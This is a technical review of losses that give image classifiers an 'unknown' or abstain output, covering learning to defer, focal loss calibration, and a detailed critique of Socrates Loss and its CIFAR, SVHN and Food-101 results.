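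Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, call a method calibrated if minimising its loss leads to this policy given unlimited data and an unrestricted model. Other authors call such a loss *consistent*, which is clearer here. Under these conditions, a classifier that minimises a consistent loss puts each image on the correct side of the threshold, but its outputs need not equal the true probabilities.

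Plain cross-entropy with K outputs and a confidence threshold is already consistent. Ni and colleagues proved that half the square of the excess penalty is at most the excess cross-entropy, so a classifier whose cross-entropy is within 0.005 of the minimum has an average penalty per image at most 0.1 above that of the best possible policy. Networks trained with this loss can still be badly overconfident, so the proof is weak evidence that a network trained on finite data is calibrated.

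Ni and colleagues also studied a design with a separate "rejector", a function trained alongside the classifier to decide when to abstain. With more than two classes, consistency is hard to achieve this way because the right decision depends only on the highest class probability, while the natural losses also depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. In one family of losses, avoiding unnecessary abstentions and avoiding unwarranted answers each require a particular ratio between two settings. These ratios are equal with two classes, but with ten classes and c = 0.2 they are 20 and 4, so no setting satisfies both. On a small ten-class dataset called yeast, the separate rejectors abstained on every test example even when the cost of abstaining was 0.4. Whether any consistent loss of this kind existed remained an open question. Mao (2025) answered it by constructing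 some in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*.

Mao also analysed losses in which abstention is an extra class in the softmax. The simplest adds two cross-entropy terms, one for the true label and one, weighted by 1 − c, for the unknown class:

loss = −log p − (1 − c) · log u

At the population optimum, the output for class k is q_k / (2 − c), where q_k is the true probability of that class, and the unknown output u is (1 − c) / (2 − c). Dividing each class output by the sum of the class outputs therefore recovers the true probabilities exactly. With c = 0.2, u is 0.44 on every image, clear or blurred, so it gives no information about any particular image. The network answers when the largest class output exceeds u, which happens when that class's true probability is above 0.8. This is the correct threshold, so the loss is also consistent.

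Much of Mao's theory concerns a stronger guarantee than ordinary consistency. The guarantee applies to restricted families of models, and to losses that are close to their minimum but have not reached it. The theory also covers two-stage training, which first trains a classifier in the usual way, then freezes it and learns only the abstention score. The table gives the average penalty per test image, in percent, for two-stage training and for two losses that train the classifier and abstention score together. Abstaining on every image gives an average penalty of c, which Mao set separately for each dataset.

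| Dataset | Always abstaining | Joint, cross-entropy | Joint, generalised cross-entropy | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 4.48 | 3.62 | 3.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | 10.40 | 14.99 | 9.54 |
| SVHN | 3 | 1.61 | 2.16 | 0.93 |

Both joint losses are consistent, yet on CIFAR-100 one of them performed almost exactly the same as abstaining on every image. Two-stage training did best on all three datasets, so training the classifier and the abstention score together wasn't necessary to get a good result. The table doesn't include a plain classifier with a confidence threshold, so it doesn't show whether a learned abstention score works better than that threshold.

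### The dispute over learning to defer

The sharpest argument about the shared softmax comes from *learning to defer*, where the extra output means "pass this to a human expert". Mozannar and Sontag proposed the standard loss in 2020. It is cross-entropy on the true label, plus a term −log u on training images that the expert labelled correctly. If the expert is right with probability a on images of a certain kind, the optimum is

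p_k = q_k / (1 + a) and u = a / (1 + a)

The network defers when u is higher than every class output. This happens when the expert is more likely to be right than the network's best guess, so the loss is consistent.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, objected that the outputs give poor estimates of the expert's accuracy, a. The estimate of a is u / (1 − u), where u is the softmax output for the unknown class. Since u can take any value between 0 and 1, the estimate can exceed 100%. For example, u = 0.75 gives an accuracy of 300%. Even the ideal outputs can obscure how much better the expert is than the network. If the expert is always right and the network can only guess between two classes, the ideal outputs are 1/4 for each of those classes and 1/2 for the unknown class.

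In Verma and Nalisnick's CIFAR-10 test, a simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five classes and guessed on the other five. The expert's estimated accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. After they capped those values at 1, the estimates had an ECE of 7.6%. Their alternative, which gives each of the K + 1 outputs its own yes-or-no probability, had an ECE of 3.0%, but its class probabilities don't have to sum to 1.

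These ECE figures measure how well the network predicts the expert's accuracy, so they are not evidence that the shared softmax miscalibrates the network's confidence in its own answers. Verma and Nalisnick set that question aside because standard corrections such as temperature scaling can be applied to the classifier part, and at the optimum p_k / (1 − u) is exactly q_k.

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) replied in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that the problem comes from treating all K + 1 outputs alike, not from the softmax. They proved that it affects every consistent loss of this type with that symmetry, including versions with no softmax. The class probabilities must sum to one, but the expert's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1 whatever those probabilities are, and a symmetric loss ignores this difference. Capping the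 estimate at 1 doesn't help much, because an expert who is right 75% of the time still gets an estimated accuracy of 100%.

Their solution is an asymmetric softmax. The K classes are normalised among themselves, as if the extra output did not exist, and the extra output gets its own formula:

exp(z_{K+1}) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_{K+1}) − max_k exp(z_k))

The maximum is over the real classes. With class logits of 4, 2 and 1 and an extra logit of 4, the classes keep their probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the extra output is also 0.84. The two largest logits are equal and their outputs are equal too, so comparing outputs leads to the same decisions as comparing logits. At the optimum, the class probabilities and the estimate of the expert's accuracy are correct without conversion.

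On CIFAR-100, with an expert who was 75% accurate on 60 of the classes, the ECE of the estimated expert accuracy fell from 18.7% with the symmetric softmax to 5.6% with the asymmetric softmax. The network also classified 93% of the images itself instead of 60%, with slightly fewer errors overall. When the expert knew only 20 classes, the ECEs of the two softmaxes differed by less than one percentage point. The separate yes-or-no outputs had an ECE close to that of the asymmetric softmax with both experts.

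So Verma and Nalisnick identified a real fault, and Cao and colleagues correctly explained its cause. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) still presents the symmetric loss as a consistent way to train a deferring classifier.

More recent work examines training rather than the optimum. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show that under the symmetric loss an image counts twice if one expert labels it correctly, and nine times if eight experts do. The asymmetric softmax avoids this, but errors in estimating the experts' accuracy still affect the gradients of the class logits. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained with the asymmetric softmax was 83% accurate with eight simulated experts and 68% accurate with 32, while a classifier trained alone scored 91% in both settings. An ordinary softmax for the classes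 with a separate yes-or-no output for each expert stayed at 91%. With real human annotators, the methods differed much less, and all but one were within about one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy. An unknown class adds only one output, so the results with many experts probably overstate the risk of adding one.

### Why a finite network may still benefit

These optima give no reason to expect better-calibrated confidence from an unknown class than from plain cross-entropy; at best, the class probabilities stay correct. A large network can tell apart every image in a real training set, so the "true" probabilities for each image are effectively 1 for its label and 0 for everything else. Like cross-entropy, the abstaining classifier's loss and the gambler's loss then reach their minimum with full confidence in the label, which leaves u at zero. Any improvement in calibration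 has to come from how training approaches that minimum or from stopping before it gets there.

Any improvement in calibration may come partly from regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a network from fitting its training set too closely. Cross-entropy pulls the logit of the true class upwards with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. With the gambler's loss, the strength is p / (p + u/o) − p, where u is the probability of the unknown class and o is the payoff. If p is 0.05, u is 0.5 and o is 2.5, the pull is 0.15 rather than 0.95. This reduces the pressure on the network to memorise labels to which it gives a low probability, and so to inflate its logits. Focal loss instead weakens the pull of images the network already gets right. Liu and colleagues believe that many of their models were also more accurate than the baseline because they learned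 more from certain images and less from uncertain ones.

It is harder to show that the gambler's loss improves a network's features. Liu and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST and plotted their internal features in two dimensions. In the ordinary network's plot, 4s were mixed with 9s, 3s with 5s and 2s with 7s, while the plot for the network trained with the gambler's loss had clear gaps between the digits. When they ranked images by the second network's highest class probability instead of u, it rejected almost the same images. This result fits their view that the features matter more than the extra output. But the evidence comes from one pair of networks on an easy dataset, and such plots can exaggerate how well groups separate.

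The optimum also doesn't determine the network's outputs for inputs unlike the training data. In another test, Liu and colleagues trained a small network on two overlapping clouds of points, then added a third cloud far from both after training. Ranking points by the entropy of an ordinary network's outputs led to the third cloud being rejected only after most of the other points. Ranking by the unknown output led to it being rejected about as early as the points on the border between the two known classes. The training data had no points near the third cloud, so this result depends on how the network happens to extrapolate and may not carry over to images.

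Training order is the third candidate. A warm-up doesn't change the population optimum, but it does change the trained network. An unknown class can limit the influence of doubtful images until the network has learned the clear ones. Mao's two-stage procedure trains the classifier first and then freezes it, which removes the risk of an early collapse into abstention but also prevents the unknown class from improving the classifier.

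## How does Socrates Loss use the unknown class to shape confidence?

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues designed Socrates Loss to make confidence match accuracy. They named it after the saying "I know that I know nothing". They wanted the network to put more probability on the unknown class than on any wrong class.

A correlation in runs of self-adaptive training on CIFAR-100 prompted this design. Each network first trained with plain cross-entropy and then switched to moving targets, at epoch 200 for a VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) and epoch 150 for a ResNet-110. At the switch, the average unknown output jumped and ECE rose with it. The change of loss may have caused both, and Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues note that a correlation doesn't show causation. They responded by using a single loss from the first epoch and making the unknown output part of the penalty.

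### One formula with three parts

For one image, the loss is

loss = −(1 − p)^γ · [t · log p + β · (1 − t) · log u]

Here p is the probability of the true class and u is the probability of the unknown class. Removing the factor (1 − p)^γ and setting β to 1 turns this loss into the one from *Self-Adaptive Training*.

The factor (1 − p)^γ is the one from focal loss, applied here to both terms.

The adaptive target t still starts at 1 and follows the network's predictions, but its speed is now adjustable:

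t ← α · t + (1 − α) · p

Here α sets how slowly the target moves and is unrelated to the earlier α, the penalty for abstaining. When t is 1, the unknown term is zero.

The new part is β, which Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues call the dynamic uncertainty penalty. If s is the largest output among the wrong classes, excluding "unknown", then β is s − u when s is larger than u, and zero otherwise. The penalty therefore applies to a low unknown output only when a wrong class has a higher one.

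The paper illustrates this with a classifier that sorts animals into predators and non-predators, with γ = 2 and α = 0.9. The example uses three images, all labelled "predator".

| Image | Predator | Non-predator | Unknown | t | β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Pink cat | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Pink toy cat | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.087 |

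The loss on the ordinary cat is tiny because the focal factor is 0.01. For the pink cat, the true-class term is 0.5 × 0.69, or 0.35, and the unknown term is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.61, or 0.08. The focal factor is 0.25, so the loss is 0.25 × 0.43, or 0.11. The toy cat has the same true-class probability as the pink cat, but "unknown" is more probable than "non-predator", so the unknown term is zero and the loss falls to 0.087.

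The toy cat example also shows why β leaves out the true class. If β compared u with the largest output overall, it would be 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the loss would penalize the network even though the unknown class already has a higher output than the only wrong class.

### What a training step does to the outputs

The pink cat has a higher loss than the toy cat, but how training changes the model's outputs for that image depends on the gradient for each logit. The paper does not give these gradients for its examples, but we can derive them from the formula.

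β and t are calculated from the network's outputs, so software that differentiates the loss automatically will include this dependence unless the programmer tells it to treat β and t as constants. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues treat them as constants in their proofs, but their pseudocode has no step that holds them fixed. The table shows how one gradient step of size 1 would change the pink cat's logits if β and t are held constant and if they are not.

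| Version of the loss | Predator (true) | Non-predator | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown term removed | +0.149 | −0.089 | −0.060 |
| β and t constant | +0.163 | −0.105 | −0.058 |
| Gradient also flows through β | +0.173 | −0.160 | −0.013 |
| Gradient flows through β and t | +0.170 | −0.158 | −0.012 |

In every version, the step lowers the unknown logit, even though the penalty arises because the unknown output is too low. The step lowers the non-predator logit more, so the unknown output's probability falls but rises relative to that of the non-predator output.

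When β is constant, the unknown term hardly changes the gradient on the unknown logit. It mainly raises the true class's logit and lowers the rival's. The focal factor also multiplies the unknown term, so the network can reduce the penalty by raising p instead of u.

The unknown logit can move up or down depending on whether the gradient flows through β. If the pink cat's outputs were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a step would lower the unknown logit by 0.013 with β held constant, but raise it by 0.024 with the gradient flowing through β.

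With β and t constant, the unknown logit rises when

β · (1 − t) · (1 − u) > u · [t + γ · p · b / (1 − p)]

where b is the loss before multiplying by the focal factor. This is easiest to satisfy when the network is confidently wrong and u is small. Suppose it gives the true class 0.1, a wrong class 0.85 and "unknown" 0.05, with t = 0.8 and γ = 2. A step then raises the unknown logit by 0.07 (0.11 if the gradient flows through β). The same step raises the true-class logit by about 0.95 and lowers the wrong class by about 1.02, so the main effect is still to correct the mistake.

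The gradients also show that t plays a different role than in *Self-Adaptive Training*, where it is the value that p moves towards. In Socrates Loss, β is zero whenever "unknown" ranks above every wrong class, which leaves focal loss multiplied by t. This loss is lowest at p = 1 for any positive t. With γ = 2, the gradient for every image pushes its true-class logit up, for any constant values of t and β. So t mainly sets how much an image counts during training and doesn't limit how confident the network can become on it.

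### A target that barely moves

The weight on the unknown term also depends on how far t has fallen. With α = 0.999, t loses at most 0.1% of its value per epoch. After 300 epochs, t is still at least 0.999^300, or 0.74, even if the image's true class had zero probability throughout, so the factor 1 − t is at most 0.26. For an image with p steady at 0.5, 1 − t reaches only 0.13.

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues chose α = 0.999 for four of their seven combinations of dataset and network: CIFAR-100 with each of three networks (a VGG-16, a ResNet-110 and a pretrained Vision Transformer), and Food-101 (photographs of 101 dishes). They trained the pretrained model for only 50 epochs, so 1 − t stayed below 0.05. For a Vision Transformer trained from scratch they chose α = 1, which keeps t at 1 and removes the unknown term from the loss. That network still has an output for the unknown class, but the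 loss only pushes it down.

The targets change faster on the two easier datasets, with α = 0.9 for SVHN and 0.8 for CIFAR-10. At 0.8, the original label makes up only 11% of the target after ten epochs. If the network keeps misclassifying an image, t soon approaches zero, and the loss can raise the unknown output until it matches the strongest wrong class. The unknown class could therefore matter much more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

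The slow target also acts as a warm-up. On CIFAR-100, β is highest early in training, when the network has learned little and often gives wrong classes a higher probability than "unknown". But with α = 0.999, 1 − t is at most 0.03 after 30 epochs, so a large β has little effect at that stage.

The condition for raising the unknown logit puts a rough ceiling on u. The ceiling is highest for an image whose true class has always had zero probability, with all the probability split between one wrong class and "unknown". If β is treated as a constant, training on such an image can raise the unknown logit only while u is below about 0.03 after 30 epochs, 0.08 after 100 and 0.18 after 300. If the gradient flows through β, the limit after 300 epochs is about 0.29.

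These limits fit part of what Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues observed with VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. On validation images, the average unknown output and the average probability of the true class both rose gradually during training. The unknown output was also higher for wrong predictions, which they present as evidence that it represents uncertainty. This evidence is weak on its own, because the true class usually has a low probability when the prediction is wrong, which leaves more for all the other outputs. The average probability of an ordinary wrong class would also rise.

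The share of validation images on which "unknown" was the largest output grew over time, which is harder to explain from the formula. On a training image in that state, β is zero and the loss pushes the unknown logit down, whether or not the gradient flows through β. These predictions must therefore come from how the network generalises. Training on similar-looking hard images may raise the unknown output for all of them, while the highest-scoring wrong class varies from image to image. On a new image of that kind, "unknown" could then score higher than each wrong class.

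### Does Socrates Loss limit overconfidence in theory?

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues give two theoretical results to explain why the loss should improve calibration. The first is that the loss has smaller gradients than cross-entropy once the network is confident. The weights then grow less, which should limit overfitting and overconfidence.

Their proof considers the start of training, when t = 1. The unknown term is then zero, and g, the ratio of the Socrates Loss gradient to the cross-entropy gradient, is the one that Mukhoti and colleagues had already derived for focal loss. With γ = 2, g is 1.16 at p = 0.2, falls below 1 when p exceeds about 0.30, and is only 0.0003 when the network is confident (p = 0.99). With γ = 1, the threshold is about 0.37. Socrates Loss therefore has larger gradients than cross-entropy when p is below the threshold and smaller ones when p is above it. This agrees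 with the researchers' observation that the weights were larger than with cross-entropy early in training and smaller later.

The proof also includes a term for the unknown class, described as a small penalty between 0 and 1. The formula given for that term can never be positive, and part of it is a derivative with respect to u that is treated as a derivative with respect to p. These errors don't affect the result at t = 1, where the term vanishes, but they mean that the proof establishes nothing about the unknown class.

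The conclusion probably holds for lower values of t too, since (1 − p)^γ multiplies both parts of the loss. With t = 0.9, γ = 2 and outputs of 0.9 for the true class, 0.08 for a wrong class and 0.02 for "unknown", the gradient on the true-class logit has a magnitude of 0.003, compared with 0.1 under cross-entropy. The focal factor again causes the reduction. It slows the growth of the logits, but training still favors larger logits because the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1.

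The second result concerns the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far a predicted distribution is from a target distribution. For target probabilities q_k and predicted probabilities p_k, it is

KL = Σ_k q_k · log(q_k / p_k)

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If the target gives all its probability to the labelled class, it is simply −log p, the ordinary cross-entropy. The claimed bound is

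loss ≥ KL − γ · H + β · (1 − t) · (1 − γ · p) · (−log u)

where H is now the entropy of the network's outputs. Training that lowers the loss also lowers the upper limit on the right-hand side. One way to lower the right-hand side is to raise H, so the bound suggests that the loss favours less confident predictions.

The proof again sets t = 1, which removes the last term and leaves the known bound for focal loss. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022) gives this bound in the same form. Mukhoti and colleagues had used it to argue that focal loss trades off accuracy on the label against a more spread-out prediction.

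Even for focal loss, the lower bound is often too loose to be informative. With t = 1, the pink cat's loss is 0.17, but the bound is −1.37. For the ordinary cat, the bound is −0.64. Neither bound is informative, because the loss can't be negative. The bound is more informative for confident mistakes, where −log p is large and the entropy is small.

The bound can fail when t falls below 1. For example, if the network gives an image's true class probability 0.01, a wrong class 0.98 and "unknown" 0.01, with t = 0.8 and γ = 2, the loss is 4.49. The formula gives a lower bound of 5.26 if the target distribution is the label, and 4.76 if the target is 0.8 for the label and 0.2 for "unknown". Both are higher than the actual loss. The error arises because the proof replaces t · (−log p) with the full cross-entropy, and the two are equal only when t = 1.

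### What focal loss does to confidence

Both proofs describe focal loss. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proved that this loss is not a proper scoring rule for any γ above zero. A network that minimized the expected focal loss would still rank the classes correctly, so it would make the right prediction, but usually with the wrong confidence.

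For the blurred photo from the previous section, the true probabilities are 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox. With γ = 2, focal loss is lowest when the network predicts about 0.49, 0.35 and 0.16, so a network that minimised the loss would be 11 percentage points underconfident on such images. With two classes and true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its confidence would be 0.69 instead of 0.9.

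Charoenphakdee and colleagues showed that whether an optimal network is underconfident or overconfident depends on the size of its largest output. When that output is above 0.5, the network is always underconfident, unless it is certain of one class. With γ = 2, this holds above about 0.30, which is also where the gradient factor g falls below 1. When the largest output is below about 0.1, which requires many classes, the network is overconfident, apart from exact ties. The entropy argument doesn't predict this overconfidence.

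They also found a formula that recovers the true probabilities from the optimum. It divides each output by the value of g at that output, then rescales the results to sum to one. For the blurred photo, this turns 0.49, 0.35 and 0.16 back into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

On simulated data, where the true probabilities were known, a network trained with focal loss was underconfident, as predicted, and the formula corrected this almost completely. Temperature scaling brought the outputs closer to the true probabilities but left a large gap. On photographs, the formula improved ECE for a ResNet-110 trained on SVHN but worsened it for one trained on CIFAR-10.

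The likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 network was not close to the population optimum. A large network that has overfitted its training set is overconfident on new images, and focal loss counteracts this by lowering confidence. Removing that effect brings the overconfidence back. The best values of γ on CIFAR-10 support this explanation, because networks more likely to overfit needed a larger γ. The best value was 0 for a ResNet-8, 1 for a ResNet-20 and 2 for a ResNet-110, and it rose to 3 when the ResNet-110 had only a tenth of the training data.

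Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, reached a similar explanation by proving that focal loss is equivalent to raising the network's confidence with a fixed formula and then applying a proper loss. To do well on that loss, the network has to be underconfident on the training data before its confidence is raised. Networks tend to be more overconfident on test data, so this underconfidence partly offsets the overconfidence there.

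This cancellation is useful, but the two errors may differ in size. Charoenphakdee and colleagues also tested focal loss on 30 other datasets, and it did worse than cross-entropy on most of them.

In the blurred photo example, the unknown term changes the confidences only slightly. Suppose a network can't tell the cat, dog and fox images apart, and its outputs settle where the average gradient is zero. With γ = 2, α = 0.999, constant β and t, and the targets that such outputs would produce after 300 epochs, Socrates Loss gives about 0.49 for cat, 0.35 for dog, 0.14 for fox and 0.03 for "unknown". The confidence in cat is the same as with focal loss alone, and the share for "unknown" comes mostly from fox, the least likely class.

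## How much does Socrates Loss gain, and how much of it is due to the unknown class?

On CIFAR-100, a VGG-16 had an ECE of 3.45% when trained with Socrates Loss and 13.17% when trained with cross-entropy. Nearly all of this gain seems to come from the focal factor, which works without an unknown class.

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues tested seven combinations of dataset and network. They trained a VGG-16 on SVHN and on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-34 on Food-101. On CIFAR-100 they used a VGG-16, a ResNet-110, a Vision Transformer (ViT) trained from scratch and a ViT pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned the pretrained ViT for 50 epochs and trained the other networks for 300. Each result is an average over five runs with different random seeds.

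The experiments compared Socrates Loss with seven other training methods: cross-entropy, focal loss, self-adaptive training, FLSD, Brier loss, CCL-SC and meta-calibration. FLSD is a version of focal loss that varies γ instead of fixing it. Brier loss is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label. CCL-SC, from *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024), adds a term that shapes the network's internal features. Meta-calibration trains against a smoothed version of ECE. The table leaves out meta-calibration because it had neither the best accuracy nor the best ECE in any setting.

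Each cell gives test accuracy, then ECE, both in percent. A dagger marks results where no run learned or where the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was above ten points.

| Setting | Socrates | Cross-entropy | Focal | FLSD | Brier | Self-adaptive | CCL-SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 88.42 / 4.39 | 88.46 / 9.09 | 88.31 / 6.27 | 88.16 / 6.29 | 87.67 / 7.21 | 88.29 / 9.00 | 87.92 / 9.57 |
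| SVHN, VGG-16 | 97.25 / 2.49 | 97.19 / 1.58 | 66.08 / 4.77 † | 81.62 / 2.31 † | 97.31 / 1.32 | 97.21 / 0.60 | 19.59 / 0.57 † |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 77.72 / 0.81 | 78.34 / 7.28 | 72.20 / 0.83 † | 74.91 / 3.27 | 78.31 / 3.08 | 13.54 / 80.98 † | 73.61 / 6.61 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.26 / 3.45 | 72.06 / 13.17 | 71.93 / 7.48 | 70.15 / 5.36 | 53.87 / 6.47 | 66.14 / 12.23 | 72.41 / 11.91 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 77.39 / 2.86 | 77.79 / 10.17 | 76.62 / 6.49 | 77.05 / 4.15 | 74.31 / 4.33 | 75.41 / 8.60 | 77.85 / 10.40 |
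| CIFAR-100, ViT from scratch | 49.07 / 4.10 | 49.00 / 16.42 | 48.30 / 8.87 | 49.11 / 10.58 | 42.85 / 2.09 | 42.82 / 21.91 | 47.63 / 11.66 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ViT | 91.83 / 5.30 | 70.98 / 1.49 † | 69.05 / 6.55 † | 77.15 / 1.68 † | 58.55 / 7.08 † | 71.27 / 1.46 † | 92.46 / 0.64 |

Socrates Loss had the lowest ECE in four of the seven settings, although it beat focal loss by only 0.02 points on Food-101. In five settings its ECE was less than half that of cross-entropy, with little drop in accuracy. The largest drop was 0.8 points, for the VGG-16 on CIFAR-100.

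On SVHN, Socrates Loss made calibration worse, raising ECE from 1.58% with cross-entropy to 2.49%. A network that is right 97% of the time can be only slightly overconfident on average, so a loss that lowers confidence can easily lower it too far. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues report that their Socrates networks were overconfident only on CIFAR-10. For the ViT trained from scratch, Brier loss had half the ECE of Socrates Loss, but its accuracy was six points lower. For the pretrained ViT, CCL-SC had lower ECE and higher accuracy than Socrates Loss.

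The pretrained ViT results are hard to interpret for another reason. Socrates Loss and CCL-SC both reached about 92% accuracy in every run, while the other methods averaged between 59% and 77% and varied widely from run to run. The formula for Socrates Loss doesn't explain this difference. With the settings used (γ = 1 and α = 0.999 for 50 epochs), the unknown term is close to zero and the loss is almost the same as focal loss with γ = 1. Yet results varied widely for both cross-entropy, which is focal loss with γ = 0, and the focal baseline, which used γ = 2. They also varied widely for self-adaptive training, which has an unknown class too. Some other difference between the runs may be responsible.

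The gain on CIFAR-10 depends on how calibration error is measured. With bins of equal width, Socrates Loss has an ECE of 4.39% and focal loss 6.27%. With bins that each hold the same number of predictions (adaptive ECE), the figures are 6.03% and 6.32%, so most of the lead disappears. In the other settings where Socrates Loss led, the two measures agree closely.

The CIFAR-10 networks were also weak. All of them, including the one trained with CCL-SC, misclassified about 12% of test images. In *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification*, a VGG-16 trained with CCL-SC made 5.97% errors on this dataset, and an ordinary one made 6.25%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already reported a VGG-16 with 6.46% errors. A network that is always overconfident cannot have an ECE above its error rate, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. An overconfident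 network with 6% errors therefore could not have the cross-entropy network's ECE of 9.09%, and a better-trained network would leave less for Socrates Loss to correct.

### Runs that failed to learn

All five CCL-SC runs on SVHN ended at exactly 19.59% accuracy, the share of the most common digit in the test set, so these networks predicted that digit for every image. They still had the lowest ECE on SVHN, 0.57%, because their confidence was also about 20%.

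Other SVHN averages mix failed runs with successful ones. For focal loss, two runs at 19.59% accuracy and three at 97.07% would produce the reported mean of 66.08% and standard deviation of 42.44. The same calculation gives one failed run out of five for FLSD and four for meta-calibration. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues acknowledge the failures of CCL-SC and meta-calibration, but they state that focal loss and FLSD converged on every dataset, while mentioning that the loss curves of both were nearly flat on SVHN. The ECE of 4.77% for focal loss is therefore an average over failed and successful runs.

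Something similar may have happened on Food-101, where focal loss had a mean accuracy of 72.20% and a standard deviation of 12.10. One run at about 51% and four at about 78% would fit these numbers, among other combinations. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues report that the loss rose in the final epochs of these runs. If one bad run explains the low average, focal loss matched Socrates Loss in accuracy and ECE in the other runs.

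Socrates Loss seems to have trained successfully in all 35 runs. This reliability is a practical advantage, but the experiments don't show that it comes from the unknown class. Cross-entropy was just as reliable in the six settings without pretraining.

### How the paper scores an "unknown" answer

Self-adaptive training had a mean accuracy of 13.54% on Food-101, with a standard deviation of 30.28. These numbers fit one run at 67.7% and four at exactly 0%. Food-101's test images are split equally among 101 classes, so a network that always predicted the same real class would score about 1%. A score of zero is plausible only if "unknown" was the top output for practically every image and counted as a wrong answer.

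The calibration results support this. If the four failed runs had similar ECEs, the reported mean and standard deviation imply an ECE of about 98.6% for each. A network would get this ECE if it predicted "unknown" with 98.6% confidence and was always marked wrong. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues do not mention "unknown" predictions in their evaluation protocol, but their results suggest that they took the largest of all K+1 outputs as the prediction and its probability as the confidence.

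These four runs look like the collapse into total abstention described earlier for the gambler's loss. On Food-101, the targets started moving in the first epoch and lost up to 10% of their value per epoch, ten times the rate in the original selective classification experiments. With 101 classes to learn, the network may not have raised the true-class probabilities before the targets fell. Moving the targets later might have prevented this, although Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues report that the problem persisted despite tuning.

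The scoring rule matters for individual images too. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat 0.35 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.40 for "unknown". Under the apparent rule, the prediction is "unknown", which is wrong, with 40% confidence. If only real classes can be predicted, the prediction is cat, which is right, with 35% confidence, or 58% after renormalising over the real classes.

This puts self-adaptive training at a disadvantage, because *Self-Adaptive Training* uses the extra output only to decide which answers to accept. Used this way on CIFAR-10, the method doesn't reduce accuracy. *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* reports an error rate of 6.16% when the method has to classify every image, slightly below the 6.25% of an ordinary network. With the VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, by contrast, Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues report an accuracy of 66.14%, six points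 below cross-entropy. Part of that gap may come from images for which the network ranked "unknown" first and the right class second.

The effect on Socrates Loss is probably small, because the slow targets in most of the CIFAR-100 runs keep the unknown output low. Validation accuracy was also about the same with the unknown term (71.74%) and without it (71.65%), so the model can't have lost many correct answers to the unknown class.

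### Most of the gain comes from the focal factor

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues also trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with altered versions of their loss. The results below are for validation images, on which the full loss gave an ECE of 3.31% with VGG-16 and 2.64% with ResNet-110.

Removing the focal factor had the largest effect, raising ECE to 11.85% for the VGG-16 and 9.27% for the ResNet-110, close to cross-entropy's 13.01% and 9.51%. Most of this effect comes from the true-class term. Removing the factor from that term alone raised the VGG-16's ECE to 11.83%, compared with 3.90% when it was removed only from the unknown term.

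The table shows how the VGG-16's ECE changed during training for different values of γ, the strength of the focal factor.

| γ | ECE, epoch 50 | ECE, epoch 100 | ECE, epoch 150 | ECE, epoch 300 | Accuracy, epoch 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | 5.19 | 8.83 | 11.85 | 72.63 |
| 1 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 4.15 | 6.86 | 72.11 |
| 2 | 5.64 | 5.06 | 3.29 | 3.31 | 71.74 |
| 3 | 8.32 | 8.71 | 7.74 | 5.46 | 71.45 |
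| 4 | 10.60 | 12.83 | 11.32 | 9.37 | 70.93 |

The best value of γ was 0 at epoch 50, 1 at epoch 100 and 2 from epoch 150 onward. This fits Komisarenko and Kull's explanation of focal loss, in which its underconfidence offsets the overconfidence caused by overfitting. Early in training, the network has overfitted little, so any focal factor makes it underconfident, but later there is more overconfidence to offset. The low final ECE therefore depends on choosing γ to suit the network and the length of training, and a poor choice can raise it by several points. Accuracy also falls steadily as γ rises, which probably explains why it is slightly lower than with cross-entropy.

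### Switching the unknown term off

Setting α = 1 reduces Socrates Loss to focal loss with an unused extra output. For the VGG-16 with γ = 2, this version had an ECE of 3.37% and an accuracy of 71.65%, compared with 3.31% and 71.74% for the full loss. The ECEs had standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.42 points across the five runs, so the 0.06-point difference is much smaller than the variation between runs.

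Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues prefer α = 0.999 because ECE oscillated more during training with α = 1. The published averages differ only slightly. From epoch 150 onward, average ECE stayed between 3.29% and 3.31% with α = 0.999 and between 3.32% and 3.88% with α = 1. Before epoch 150, it was lower with α = 1.

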